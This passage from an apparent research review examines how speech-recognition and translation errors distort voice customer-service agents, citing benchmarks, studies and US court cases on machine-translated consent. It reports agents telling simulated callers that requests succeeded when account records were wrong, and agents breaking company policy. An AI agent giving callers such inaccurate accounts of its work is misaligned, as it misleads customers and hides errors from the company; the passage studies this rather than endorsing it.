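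This method is most likely to do harm with names. *DeRAGEC* (2025) explains that language models favour frequent words and have trouble recovering rare names missing from the candidates. The same preference can lead a model to replace a name that the recogniser got right. Suppose a Portuguese customer called Peres phones a Spanish company, and the candidate list contains both "Peres" and "Pérez". The two sound alike to many speakers, and the language model may well choose "Pérez" because it is a very common Spanish surname. The corrected transcript then looks more natural than the original but refers to another customer.

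In one example from *CoVoGER*, three candidate outputs give a man's surname as "Parreggia", "Perezza" and "O'Perez", and the language model writes "Pereyra". Yang and colleagues present this as a successful correction. A model may correctly guess the name of a public figure who appeared in its training data, but it has no such knowledge of most customers, and a wrong guess would look as convincing as a correct one.

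*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) found that language models with simple correction instructions also add content that isn't in the audio. It proposes checking whether a transcript seems to contain an error before correcting it, and verifying the model's answer afterwards. A stricter safeguard is to let the model only choose among candidate transcripts. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a test on West Frisian, included instructions that asked the model only for the number of the best candidate. This prevents the model from inventing names, but also from recovering a name that no candidate contains. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, rates the robustness of re-ranking candidates as medium to high and that of writing a new transcript as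 low to medium.

Both methods depend on which candidates are in the list. Yang and colleagues point out that the top candidates often differ only in punctuation or small words. Those differences can be useful, since one candidate may have question marks that another lacks, but a list of five can also repeat *setenta* five times. They tried keeping the top candidate and drawing four more at random according to the recogniser's probabilities. If *sesenta* had a probability of 0.45, at least one of the four would contain it about 90 per cent of the time. The mixed lists helped GPT-4o with every size of Whisper model, though only barely with the largest. They made the trained Qwen model worse with that largest size. Producing a mixed list and correcting it took about 0.8 seconds per second of speech, which the researchers say may be too slow for live use.

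### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can produce fluent text even when there is no speech. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript works like a language model guided by sound, and it tends to write a likely sentence even when the audio contains little useful information. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts of people talking contained invented text. The rates are far higher on audio without speech.

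Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played recordings without speech to several versions of Whisper, so any words in the output were invented. He also used synthetic speech to test whether the same systems transcribed phrases that were in the audio. The table compares the standard model with a Malay version trained to output no text for non-speech audio.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Malaysian-turbo-v3 |
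|---|---|---|
| Invented words on room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Invented words on music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Invented words on other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malay version invents much less text, but it also misses more than half of the phrases that people do say. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both silent clips with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. His best version wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips (2.4 per cent) and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of a set of difficult real recordings without voices, down from 99.9 per cent. He works for a company and tested his own model on his own benchmark, so these gains need an independent check.

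Other measured hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 vary with the audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a 2025 measurement of 40.3 per cent. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 86.8 per cent on its combined test set and between 73.6 and 95.2 per cent on the individual collections.

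How often this would happen on a service call depends mainly on whether stretches without speech reach the recogniser. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips of recorded conference calls for clear signs of invented or endlessly repeated text and found them in only 31. The same search of 8,000 unedited YouTube clips with heavy background noise found them in 4,376. Service calls contain hold music, typing, and pauses while the caller looks for a card. Speech in the same clip may not prevent invented text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that adding sounds before and after clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly often made it invent text.

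Whisper can invent repeated acknowledgements, which is a particular problem when the agent has just asked for permission. If the agent asks "Shall I charge your card?" and the caller says nothing, Whisper could transcribe a few seconds of background noise as "okay". The translator would translate the word correctly, and the record of the call would show an authorisation.

A company can put a voice detector in front of the recogniser so that only speech gets through. Whisper's standard software can also estimate how likely it is that a clip contains no speech, and use that estimate to discard text. But Zolkepli reports that vLLM, which many companies use to run models, doesn't offer this setting, so a company may lose the protection if it runs its trial on the standard software and its live service on vLLM.

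### Do people notice?

People who don't know the source language are poor at spotting translation errors, so a human agent may not catch them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read her messages in Spanish and in English translation, rated each translation, and picked which of two photographs showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations contained an error. In one, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" (I stepped on letters and signs in many languages) became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The photographs for that message showed a floor covered in letters and a wall of handwritten notes.

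Visitors with no Spanish didn't rate the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was odd, as with "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, so the study could have missed a small difference. Visitors with some Spanish noticed odd English but not fluent mistakes, and only the 36 with a high level of Spanish noticed both. Misleading errors made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong photograph more often, but did not make people significantly less confident in their choices.

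These visitors were in much the same position as an agent reading Núria's words in English. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) examined the opposite direction, which resembles an agent checking what the software is about to tell Núria in Spanish. The 72 participants, who spoke English and little or no Spanish, read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to pass on or needed a bilingual reviewer. They judged 73 per cent of the good translations safe, but sent only 51 per cent of the bad ones for review. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but would still have passed on about half of the bad translations.

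Knowing the language and hearing the speaker only partly solves the problem. In a second experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, 36 native German speakers corrected German transcripts while listening to the recordings once, and removed a little under half of the errors. A call-centre agent would have to do this while holding a conversation.

### Ways to keep the doubt visible

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether marking doubtful words helps people correct errors. Each participant worked once without marks, once with about 4 per cent of the words underlined, and once with 13 to 21 per cent underlined. Errors fell by 47, 48 and 45 per cent respectively, which is no real difference. When few words were underlined, people were more likely to change an underlined word than another. The marks therefore attracted attention, but not enough of it went to actual errors to improve the result.

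Ki and colleagues also tried marking errors and compared this with three other kinds of help. Participants judged each translation first without help and then with one of the four kinds.

| Help | Correct decisions alone | Correct decisions with help | Bad translations recognised with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% |
| Short explanation by a language model | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
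| Back-translation into English | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% |

Highlighting was the only help that brought no significant improvement. The marks were on Spanish words, and one participant called them useless because they didn't explain what the words meant. The group given the table of questions had the best final results, although it was also the best before it had any help. To make the table, software wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each from both the original and the back-translation. For a bill, a row might read "How much is due?", with "60 euros" next to "70 euros", which an agent can understand without knowing any Spanish.

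None of these aids would have caught the mistake in Núria's amount, because they compare a translation with its source, and the source already contained the wrong word, *setenta*. To expose a recognition error, the screen has to show the recogniser's uncertainty in a language the agent reads, for example "seventy (or sixty?) euros". Kuhn's participants had to work out for themselves which was right, but the agent can ask the customer. Neither experiment tested this use of marks.

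Software can pass the same information to the language model, as in "me cobran setenta (0.55) / sesenta (0.45) euros hoy". This shows which word is doubtful and what else it could be, unlike the general warning that Jung and Choi tried without success. The *CoVoGER* results are some evidence that a strong or specially trained model can use a list of candidates. But the correction step in those tests produced a single clean sentence, which didn't show any doubt that remained. In a cascade with translation, the translator would have to include both amounts in its output.

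A model that receives the text's uncertainty along with the text can ask the caller or decline to act. It should ask when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of asking. If correcting a wrong charge costs a company 20 euros and asking costs 50 cents of call time, asking saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 0.50/20, or 2.5 per cent. The model should therefore ask about any amount with a confidence score below 0.975. This rule works only if the scores are well calibrated. If amounts that score 0.98 are right only 90 per cent of the time, the model won't ask, and the company will lose an average of 2 euros per charge to save 50 cents.

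Some voice agents don't check what they heard even when they should. *SpokenUS* (2026), which tests agents with a simulated spoken customer, examined the conversations that recognition errors damaged most. A misheard value tended to stay until the end of the conversation, with neither side correcting or confirming it. Confidence scores miss about half of the wrong words, so a company can't rely on them alone to decide when an agent should ask about an amount.

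## Simulated customer calls with account systems

To find out whether a misheard word leads to a wrong charge, researchers have to let an agent handle a whole call and then check the account. Testing on real customers would be slow and risky, so researchers have a language model play the customer. They give it an identity, a goal and a synthetic voice, and have it call the agent. The agent's tools work normally but change only test records. After the call, a program compares the records with what they should contain.

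A test based on Núria's call would start with a database in which she owes 60 euros. The simulated caller would be instructed to ask in Spanish whether the company is charging her that amount today, and to authorise nothing. The database should be unchanged after the call. An agent that charges her 60 or 70 euros fails, whichever program in the cascade made the mistake, and the researchers would have to go through the logs to find out which one did.

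The comparison works only if each scenario has one right outcome. In EVA-Bench, the ServiceNow test mentioned earlier, Bogavelli and colleagues therefore give each simulated caller rules for every choice. For example, a caller might have to accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and decline it otherwise. The system fails the task if it makes even one wrong or extra change to the records, or misses a required one.

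Simulated callers also make mistakes, which can look like the agent's. In trials with four of the agents, software checks rejected 12 per cent of the calls, usually because the caller hung up too soon or broke its rules. The team reran those calls. Callers that pass the checks are probably easier to deal with than real ones, because they are instructed to give names and codes clearly and don't deliberately interrupt.

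### Misheard codes and unfinished requests

EVA-Bench has 213 scenarios about flight changes, personnel matters in healthcare, and computer support, all in English. Callers must give many key details, including confirmation codes, licence numbers and employee numbers. Bogavelli and colleagues ran every scenario five times with each of 12 agents. Seven were cascades without a translator, three were direct-audio models that produce their own speech, and two took in audio but used a separate speech synthesiser. The table shows how often each cascade left the records in exactly the right state.

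| Recogniser | Language model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% |
| Parakeet 1.1 | Gemma 4 31B | 63.7% |
| Nova-3 | GPT-5.4 | 60.9% |
| Nova-3 | GPT-5.4 mini | 46.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3.5 27B | 41.7% |
| Ink-whisper | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.4% |
| Cohere Transcribe | Gemma 4 26B | 33.8% |

The team also measured how many of the callers' key entities each recogniser got right. Scribe got nearly all of them right, and the others got between 59 and 78 per cent. Across the seven cascades, this accuracy correlated with the share of tasks completed at 0.93, and almost as strongly within each of the three kinds of service. Cascades that got fewer than 70 per cent of key entities right completed 37 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 60 per cent for the rest.

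A link this strong is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), and one obvious reason for it is that an agent that mishears a confirmation code can't find the booking. But the result doesn't prove that better recognition would raise completion by that much, because each recogniser came with a particular language model. Only the two Nova-3 cascades share a recogniser. Their entity accuracy was similar, yet task completion was 14 points higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.4 mini. The language model is the most likely reason, although the two cascades also had different speech synthesisers. Testing all six recognisers with the same language model would settle how much recognition affects completion. The scenarios also depend on codes more than many service calls do, so the link may be weaker elsewhere.

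Many failed calls ended in silence instead of a wrong value. The Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 cascade reached a proper end in only 66 per cent of its calls. In five of the seven cascades, more than half of the calls that ended in silence did so after the caller had said fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct". Callers tend to give permission in such short phrases. If the agent misses a "yes", it wastes the customer's time but doesn't charge her card without permission.

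Running each scenario five times also showed that a system that succeeds once often fails on another attempt. Bogavelli and colleagues count a call as accurate if the records are right and the agent speaks the details correctly, invents nothing important and doesn't seriously break company policy. The Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 cascade did best, with 50 per cent of calls accurate. It succeeded at least once in 81 per cent of scenarios, but its estimated chance of succeeding all five times was only 22 per cent. If all scenarios were equally hard, that chance would be 0.504⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the failures are concentrated in certain scenarios.

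Checking the database can't catch a code that the agent reads out wrongly, because the record is correct. Bogavelli and colleagues had a model listen to the agents' speech and compare it with the text they were supposed to say. The best cascade spoke 98.9 per cent of its turns correctly and the worst 91.3 per cent. If errors are independent, the best would get through a call with ten such turns without a mistake 90 per cent of the time and the worst 40 per cent. The three direct-audio models scored between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent, but on an easier test. They produce no text to compare with the speech, so the listening model checked only the names, codes and amounts they spoke.

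### Accents and background noise

Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 of the scenarios with a French-accented caller, with café noise, and with both. The three direct-audio models that produce their own speech held up much better than the cascades.

| Change to the caller's audio | Average change in tasks completed, cascades | Average change, direct-audio models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
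| Café noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Accent and noise | −19 points | Less than 5 points |

For the cascades, the combined loss is nearly the sum of the two separate losses. This fits the earlier finding that a transcript made from poor audio leaves out information that a later program can't restore. The evidence is limited, because the three direct-audio models come from only two companies and the French-accented voices differed from the standard ones in more than accent. The cascades also varied widely, and the two most robust lost mainly speed and smoothness, as the direct-audio models did. A cascade with well-chosen parts may therefore be nearly as robust as those models.

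In quiet conditions, direct-audio models had no clear advantage in completing tasks. The best cascade completed 73.6 per cent of tasks and the best direct-audio model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, completed 73.9 per cent, while another direct-audio model completed 34.5 per cent. The direct-audio models replied on time in 83 per cent of turns, against 55 per cent for the cascades, but they broke company policy in 78 per cent of their calls, against 53 per cent. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that the policy comparison may be unfair, since an agent that falls silent halfway through a call has fewer chances to break a rule.

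In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) introduced a second benchmark, VAmoS Energy, with a more difficult kind of noise. It simulates 100 calls to an electricity company's billing line. They tested 14 agents, none with a translator, and ran each call three times with different background sounds. They excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls because of faults in the test itself. In the remaining 3,798, the agents did everything right in 38.7 per cent of calls without background sound, 41.4 per cent with street noise, 27.4 per cent with café chatter and 8.6 per cent with a television on. Nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the television calls.

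The television was quiet and is very unlikely to have drowned out the caller. Its energy was set at 0.3 per cent of a reference level for speech, or about 25 decibels lower, whereas the Korean question-answering test described earlier used noise as loud as the speaker or louder. In the logs, agents still treated the broadcast as the caller's words, answered it, or broke off their own replies because of it. A voice detector like the one that keeps hold music away from Whisper wouldn't help much, because the television also produces speech. The software would have to work out which voice belongs to the caller. Some of the agents might have done better with other settings, since the team ran the OpenAI Realtime models without noise reduction and switched off noise removal in another product, Vapi.

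### Satisfied callers and wrong accounts

Callers in VAmoS Energy make two to four requests each, such as recording a payment, setting up instalments or switching to paperless bills. The agent has 16 tools, which connect to a copy of the payment service Stripe and to the loan software Apache Fineract. A call has to meet three conditions. The agent must verify the caller's identity before opening the account or revealing anything from it. It must make exactly the right account changes, in the right order and with the right values. It must also do whatever else the task requires, such as quoting an instalment plan and waiting for the caller's answer before creating it.

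The agents met the identity condition in 99.0 per cent of calls but made the right account changes in only 54.8 per cent. This is partly because ordinary software keeps the account locked until the caller's details match, whatever the language model does. An agent that never identifies the caller also meets the condition, as long as it reveals nothing. No comparable software checks whether the caller asked for a particular change, so that check depends entirely on the language model. This gives some support to the separate authorisation record described earlier, which would let ordinary software block a charge in the same way. Nobody has tested such a record in these calls.

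Some of the missing or wrong account changes, which occurred in 45 per cent of calls, had causes other than mishearing. Some agents omitted a change the caller had confirmed because the caller had already moved on to the next request. Every agent failed three of the 100 tasks. In each, the caller had an overdue instalment but no unpaid bill. The main account tool covers only unpaid bills, so it returned zero, and the agents repeated that figure without checking the tool for instalments. Meyer and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the agents recognised names and amounts, so their results can't show how many of the errors began in speech recognition. Five of the tasks test whether agents confuse speech acts by recording a promise to pay later as a payment, but the team gives no separate score for them.

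The agents succeeded in 56.3 per cent of calls with two requests, 34.9 per cent with three and 23.8 per cent with four. These groups contain different tasks, so the number of requests may not be the only reason for the fall. When the team selected hard tasks for the benchmark, it estimated each task's success rate by multiplying one agent's success rates for the separate requests, much like the earlier chain calculation. The estimates for the 100 chosen tasks averaged 27 per cent, and the 14 agents achieved 29.1 per cent, a closer match than should be expected from an estimate based on a single agent.

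The simulated callers often didn't notice that something had gone wrong. They said they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2 per cent) had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the agent recorded it, or for how much. A company that measures its agent by asking "Did we resolve your issue today?" would count all 2,072 calls as successes.

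The callers' opinions were still somewhat informative. If the 2,072 calls with a satisfied caller are all among the 3,798 that the team counted, the agents succeeded in 46 per cent of them and in only about 9 per cent of the others. A caller's dissatisfaction is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the call failed, although most calls with a satisfied caller failed too. Some of those 1,122 failures were minor for the customer, because an agent fails a call by leaving out a single required figure. Real customers might be more suspicious than a language model playing one, and they can discover some errors later from their bank statements.

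These figures depend on the program that decided whether a call had succeeded. Meyer and colleagues first used a program that searched for fixed patterns, but an agent can state an amount as "sixty-five fifty-two" or "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents", and the program sometimes mistook a postcode for a quantity. They therefore switched to a language model and gave it a list of precise checks, such as whether the agent had stated a certain figure, within a certain tolerance, in the relevant part of the call. On 744 checks from a trial run, its results matched those of the pattern program 99.1 per cent of the time. Each call involves several checks, so agreement on whole calls was slightly lower, at 85 out of 88. When the language model was given a looser description of what to look for, the results had matched on 76 out of 88 calls.

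The team checked 228 calls by hand, because two programs can agree and both be wrong. A balanced sample of 72 contained no wrong verdicts. Among 116 calls that looked suspicious, 43 were successes wrongly marked as failures, and one was a failure marked as a success. Most of the remaining mistakes are probably also successes marked as failures, so the agents' true success rates are probably slightly higher than their scores. Veris AI, the company behind the study, built the platform that ran the calls and has an interest in showing that voice agents need this kind of testing. But it published the agents' code and a list of the test's faults.

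One such fault was in how the identity check compared names. It used Soundex, an old method that keeps a name's first letter and reduces the rest to a rough code for its consonants. Soundex gives Vives and Vivas the same code, V120, so the check would accept one customer's name for the other's. But it would reject "Bives", which sounds the same as Vives in Spanish, because the first letter is different. In the test, it rejected "Kamila" for Camila. About 29 per cent of successful calls depended on this loose matching, so an exact comparison of names would have made the results much worse. The check also required an account number and one other detail, which made a mix-up between two customers less likely.

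Direct-audio models took the first four places in VAmoS Energy, with Grok Voice completing the most calls, at 44.7 per cent. The best cascade, from ElevenLabs, came fifth with 36.4 per cent. This is weak evidence for direct audio, because six of the eight cascades used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model, while the direct-audio models were among their makers' newest. One of the direct-audio models, GPT-Live, also uses a separate text model for its tool calls.

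A cascade's performance can depend heavily on how its parts are connected. Two cascades used the same recogniser (Nova-3), language model (GPT-4.1 mini) and speech synthesiser, but connected them with different software. The one built with LiveKit completed 29.4 per cent of calls, and the one built with Pipecat completed 17.3 per cent. Scoring the three models separately would not have revealed this difference.

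### The right tool with the wrong values

In calls that use real audio, it is hard to tell whether the recogniser or the language model caused a failure. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the audio. A language model writes the caller's turns, and the agent's model receives them as if they were transcripts. The benchmark, from the voice technology company Smallest AI, has 490 scenarios in English, Spanish and five Indian languages, with no translation between them.

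The simulated company systems respond to the values the agent sends. In one scenario, the agent phones a Gujarati-speaking farmer for a dairy cooperative and learns that she has no milk to deliver because a cow is ill. The system confirms the entry only if the agent sends the right collection centre, the evening shift and the category for cattle health. With any other values, it replies that it has recorded nothing.

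Mishra and colleagues tested seven models, one of which did badly at everything. The table gives the lowest and highest scores of the other six, as a percentage of the points available.

| What the test measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right tool | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Sending the right values | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| Reaching the result the caller asked for | 42.4 | 73.3 |
| Overall score | 49.5 | 73.9 |

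The six models would score about equally on a test that checked only which tool they chose. But choosing `charge_card` correctly doesn't help a customer if the amount is wrong. Function-calling scores that don't check values are therefore a poor measure of how well a service agent performs.

The models also differed in whether they followed rules about consent and identity, and in whether what they told the caller matched what the tools had returned. Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged these points. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on exact checks of the tool calls (65.5 against 63.2), but far worse on the judged points (59.0 against 82.7). Before the study, the team had tested the judge on a call in which the agent's only error was acting without the caller's consent. The judge marked the consent rule as broken but the tool call as successful, as it should when, for example,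 a charge goes through without authorisation. No one has yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers on the full benchmark, and it graded each call only once.

Some errors appeared in the text sent to the speech synthesiser. Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations. A Hindi synthesiser can't pronounce this text correctly, so the caller would hear a garbled answer even though the model had understood the request.

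MTVA-Bench contains too few faulty transcripts to be a good source on how language models deal with them. Ten scenarios have garbled words, and 43 have a caller's turn split into several messages, for instance in the middle of a long number. The other 437 give the model clean text. Only 32 to 40 of the damaged calls per model produced a usable score, which Mishra and colleagues say is too few for general claims. The large differences in the table arose mostly with clean transcripts. Faulty ones would presumably widen the gap between how often models choose the right tool and how often they send the right values, since a garbled digit rarely changes which tool the agent needs.

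### Calls in several languages

All but one of the models in MTVA-Bench scored highest in English. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 79.5 in English, 70.9 in Spanish and 67.0 in Hindi. The scenarios differ from language to language, so the gaps may come from the tasks. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it uses the same 150 tasks, adapted to six languages and reviewed by native speakers. The researchers ran 4,500 calls with direct-audio models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Several of them work for Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

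On average, the models completed nearly as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, with gaps of at most 3.2 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points in Mandarin and 14.7 points in Korean. Much of the loss came at the start of the call, when the agent had to find the customer by name. With the OpenAI and Google models, an exact search for the name succeeded in 81 to 85 per cent of calls in English, 60 to 74 per cent in Mandarin and 26 to 56 per cent in Korean.

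These errors resemble translation errors, although the agents had no separate translator. Their instructions required every tool call to be in English. The Korean and Mandarin callers gave the family name first, but the agents often searched as if the given name had come first. In Mandarin, this happened even when the caller had spelled the name correctly in Latin letters. A direct-audio model therefore still converts between languages, but it does so internally, so the company has no intermediate text to check.

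Storing names in the customers' own script had mixed results as a remedy. On 30 Mandarin tasks, it raised OpenAI's completion rate from 36.7 to 53.3 per cent and made no difference to Google's. On 30 Hindi tasks, it lowered OpenAI's from 63.3 to 36.7 per cent. These changes amount to only five and eight tasks, so they could partly be chance, but a company would be wise to test each language separately before converting its records.

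The test makes the agents look safer than they are because the simulated caller read a transcript of what the agent meant to say instead of listening to the agent's speech. A mispronounced amount therefore couldn't mislead the caller. Ray and colleagues found 1,094 such errors in numbers, dates and currencies among 72,164 spoken turns (about 1.5 per cent), and none could affect whether a task succeeded.

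*VoiceAgentBench* (2025) also tests tool calls in English and Indian languages, using 6,134 spoken queries. However, the queries are fixed recordings, so no caller can object when an agent repeats the wrong amount.

### The missing translator

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tests translation in simulated conversations, but without speech or account systems. An interpreting program translates between two people who speak different languages. The conversations came from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. In the interactive version, language models played both people, and each saw only translations of what the other had written. A mistranslation could therefore affect the reply, as it could in a service call.

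For every scenario, a language model wrote a checklist covering meaning (including names and quantities), the purpose of the message (including its speech act and tone), and politeness and social conventions. All ten interpreting programs did best on meaning, worse on purpose and worst on social conventions. Preserving the facts therefore didn't guarantee that a question still came across as a question. The checklist scores speech acts together with tone and natural phrasing, so it doesn't show how often a translation turned a question into permission.

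In six-turn conversations, the stronger programs met 92 to 94 per cent of the requirements for each turn. The translator NLLB and a small language model, Tiny Aya, met only 45 to 47 per cent. In most cases the scores didn't fall as the conversation went on, so mistakes generally didn't accumulate. But Haznitrama and Oh also scored each conversation as a whole, for example on whether it stayed consistent and reached its goal. By that measure, the best program lost about one point and NLLB lost four.

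Translation programs did better on a set of difficult messages when they were given more context. Their success rate was 36.4 per cent with a bare instruction, 40.3 per cent with a description of the scene, and 51.3 per cent with detailed guidance on the message's purpose and both cultures. A service company could similarly tell its translation program that the call is about a bill and what the agent has just asked. Human judges still need to confirm the gains in a real service, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, graded the results and was also one of the ten programs tested.

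None of these benchmarks covers the whole cascade. The table compares them with the Telugu quiz experiment, in which Akkiraju and colleagues did put a translator between the recogniser and the language model.

| Test | Caller's speech | Separate translator | Account system | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogavelli and colleagues | Synthetic | No | Yes | English |
| Meyer and colleagues | Synthetic | No | Yes | English |
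| Mishra and colleagues | None (text only) | No | Yes | Seven |
| Ray and colleagues | Synthetic | No | Yes | Six |
| Haznitrama and Oh | None (text only) | Yes | No | Four |
| Akkiraju and colleagues | Real recordings | Yes | No | Telugu and English |

The lack of a benchmark isn't a sign that nobody uses the arrangement, since companies already offer agents that work through English.

Ray and colleagues already have much of what such a test needs, including the same tasks in Spanish and English, linked to test accounts. Someone could connect a cascade to those accounts and run the Spanish calls in four versions, giving the language model the correct Spanish text, the recogniser's transcript, an English translation of the correct text, or an English translation of the transcript. Comparing the final accounts would show how many wrong changes come from recognition, how many from translation,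 and how many occur only when the two combine. The scenarios would also have to include callers who ask about a charge, refuse one or agree to one conditionally, because in a call like Núria's the agent should charge nothing.

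## Records from real calls and translated encounters

Simulated calls can't show how often real customers are charged for something they never agreed to, and companies publish little about it. The best public records of translation errors affecting consent come from American criminal courts. When a driver disputes a police search, the court has to establish what the officer asked and what the driver understood.

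### "Can I search the car?"

On 21 September 2017, a Kansas trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described the encounter in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018).

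After giving the driver a warning, the trooper asked more questions and learned there was $7,700 in cash in the car. He testified that he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his own eyes and to the car. According to the trooper, the driver replied "yeah, yeah go". The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

A camera in the patrol car recorded the conversation, but nobody had a record of what the trooper typed or what the screen showed, so the Spanish wording in the case is a reconstruction. According to evidence at the hearing, Google Translate turns "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and turns that back into "Can I find the car". *Buscar* usually means to look for something. The Spanish is a grammatical question, but it doesn't clearly ask for permission to go through the car's contents. One of the two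 professional interpreters who testified about the translation said that a Spanish speaker would have to make an assumption about what the question meant.

The recording suggests that the driver was struggling to understand. Shortly before he agreed, he said something about looking for an object in front of the car, then asked "How?" or "What?" (the Spanish *cómo* can mean either). When asked whether he understood, he said no. The trooper typed again, and the driver answered "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." One interpreter counted nine times during the stop when he said he didn't understand.

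The government had to prove that the driver's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court ruled that it had not. No evidence showed which question his "yes" answered, and he might have thought he was responding to a command. The court also did not accept his standing at the roadside without protest as consent, since he testified that he didn't know he had a choice.

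The government then argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith. Courts sometimes let prosecutors use evidence from an unlawful search on that ground. The court said that relying on the program might be reasonable for basic facts, such as a name or a destination, but not for obtaining consent, especially when the trooper had more reliable options. It barred prosecutors from using the drugs as evidence.

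A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in 2017, in a case involving a similar question, "¿Puedo buscar?". The officer had also asked in English, and the driver opened the trunk, which suggested that he had understood.

### Requests spoken into a phone

The Kansas trooper typed his questions, so no speech recogniser was involved. Two Pennsylvania cases involved both speech recognition and translation because the officers and drivers spoke into a phone app.

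In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania lists some of the app's errors. The driver's boyfriend drove a truck, but in the app's English translation he "is a trailer". When the officer asked whether police had stopped her, the app translated this into a Spanish question about whether she would "go by" the police.

The officer asked to search the car by saying "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" A government linguist translated the app's Spanish version back into English as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right". The app seems to have attached "okay?", the only part that made the officer's sentence a request, to "to make sure". The driver said "uh-huh" and nodded.

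The court didn't accept the linguist's translation as proven, because the government hadn't called her to testify. It added that the translation wouldn't have helped the government, since an officer's statement that he likes to search is more coercive than a question. Something similar happened to Núria's question about her bill, but here the lost question was the officer's. The opinion doesn't establish whether the recogniser or the translator changed the sentence. The court found that the government hadn't proved consent, but a car search can be lawful on other grounds, and the court denied the motion to suppress.

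In the other case, a pause mid-sentence made the app stop recording and start translating. Judge Dubow reports in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021) that some of the driver's long answers produced no translation and others became nonsense, such as "the suitcase with the coat over coat". A voice agent can make the same mistake if it treats a caller's pause as the end of a turn.

The trooper in that case asked to "see" the driver's luggage, which was ambiguous even before the app translated it. The driver said yes and took out a suitcase. The trooper then pointed to a different bag, which contained marijuana. The Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld the suppression of the evidence, partly because the trooper had a Spanish consent form in his car and didn't use it. An earlier panel of the same court had found the consent valid.

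Courts sometimes accept machine translation. In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), Judge Griffin upheld a search after a driver read a typed translation and nodded. The defence produced screenshots in which Google Translate had turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register". That word was presumably *registrar*, which can mean either "search" or "register", so the translation may have been correct. The appeal court found no evidence of a mistranslation at the stop, and the driver had shown no confusion. The lack of evidence about the translation counted against the driver, unlike in the Kansas case, where the missing text had counted against the government.

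### What applies to a service call

The legal rule doesn't apply to customer service calls, because it limits searches by the police, who have a power over drivers that a company doesn't have over its callers. A dispute about a card payment comes under other laws, with different rules about who has to prove what.

In customer service, as in Kansas, a recorded "yes" proves little without the translated question, so the authorisation record described earlier includes that question. A company should be able to keep it more easily than a trooper could, because the company's software already handles all the text and can save it automatically.

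The Kansas court's distinction between basic facts and consent is also useful for customer service, but a company can't treat all basic facts as low-risk. A trooper who misunderstands a driver's destination can ask again, while a wrong name in a service call can open the wrong account.

### Published results from service use

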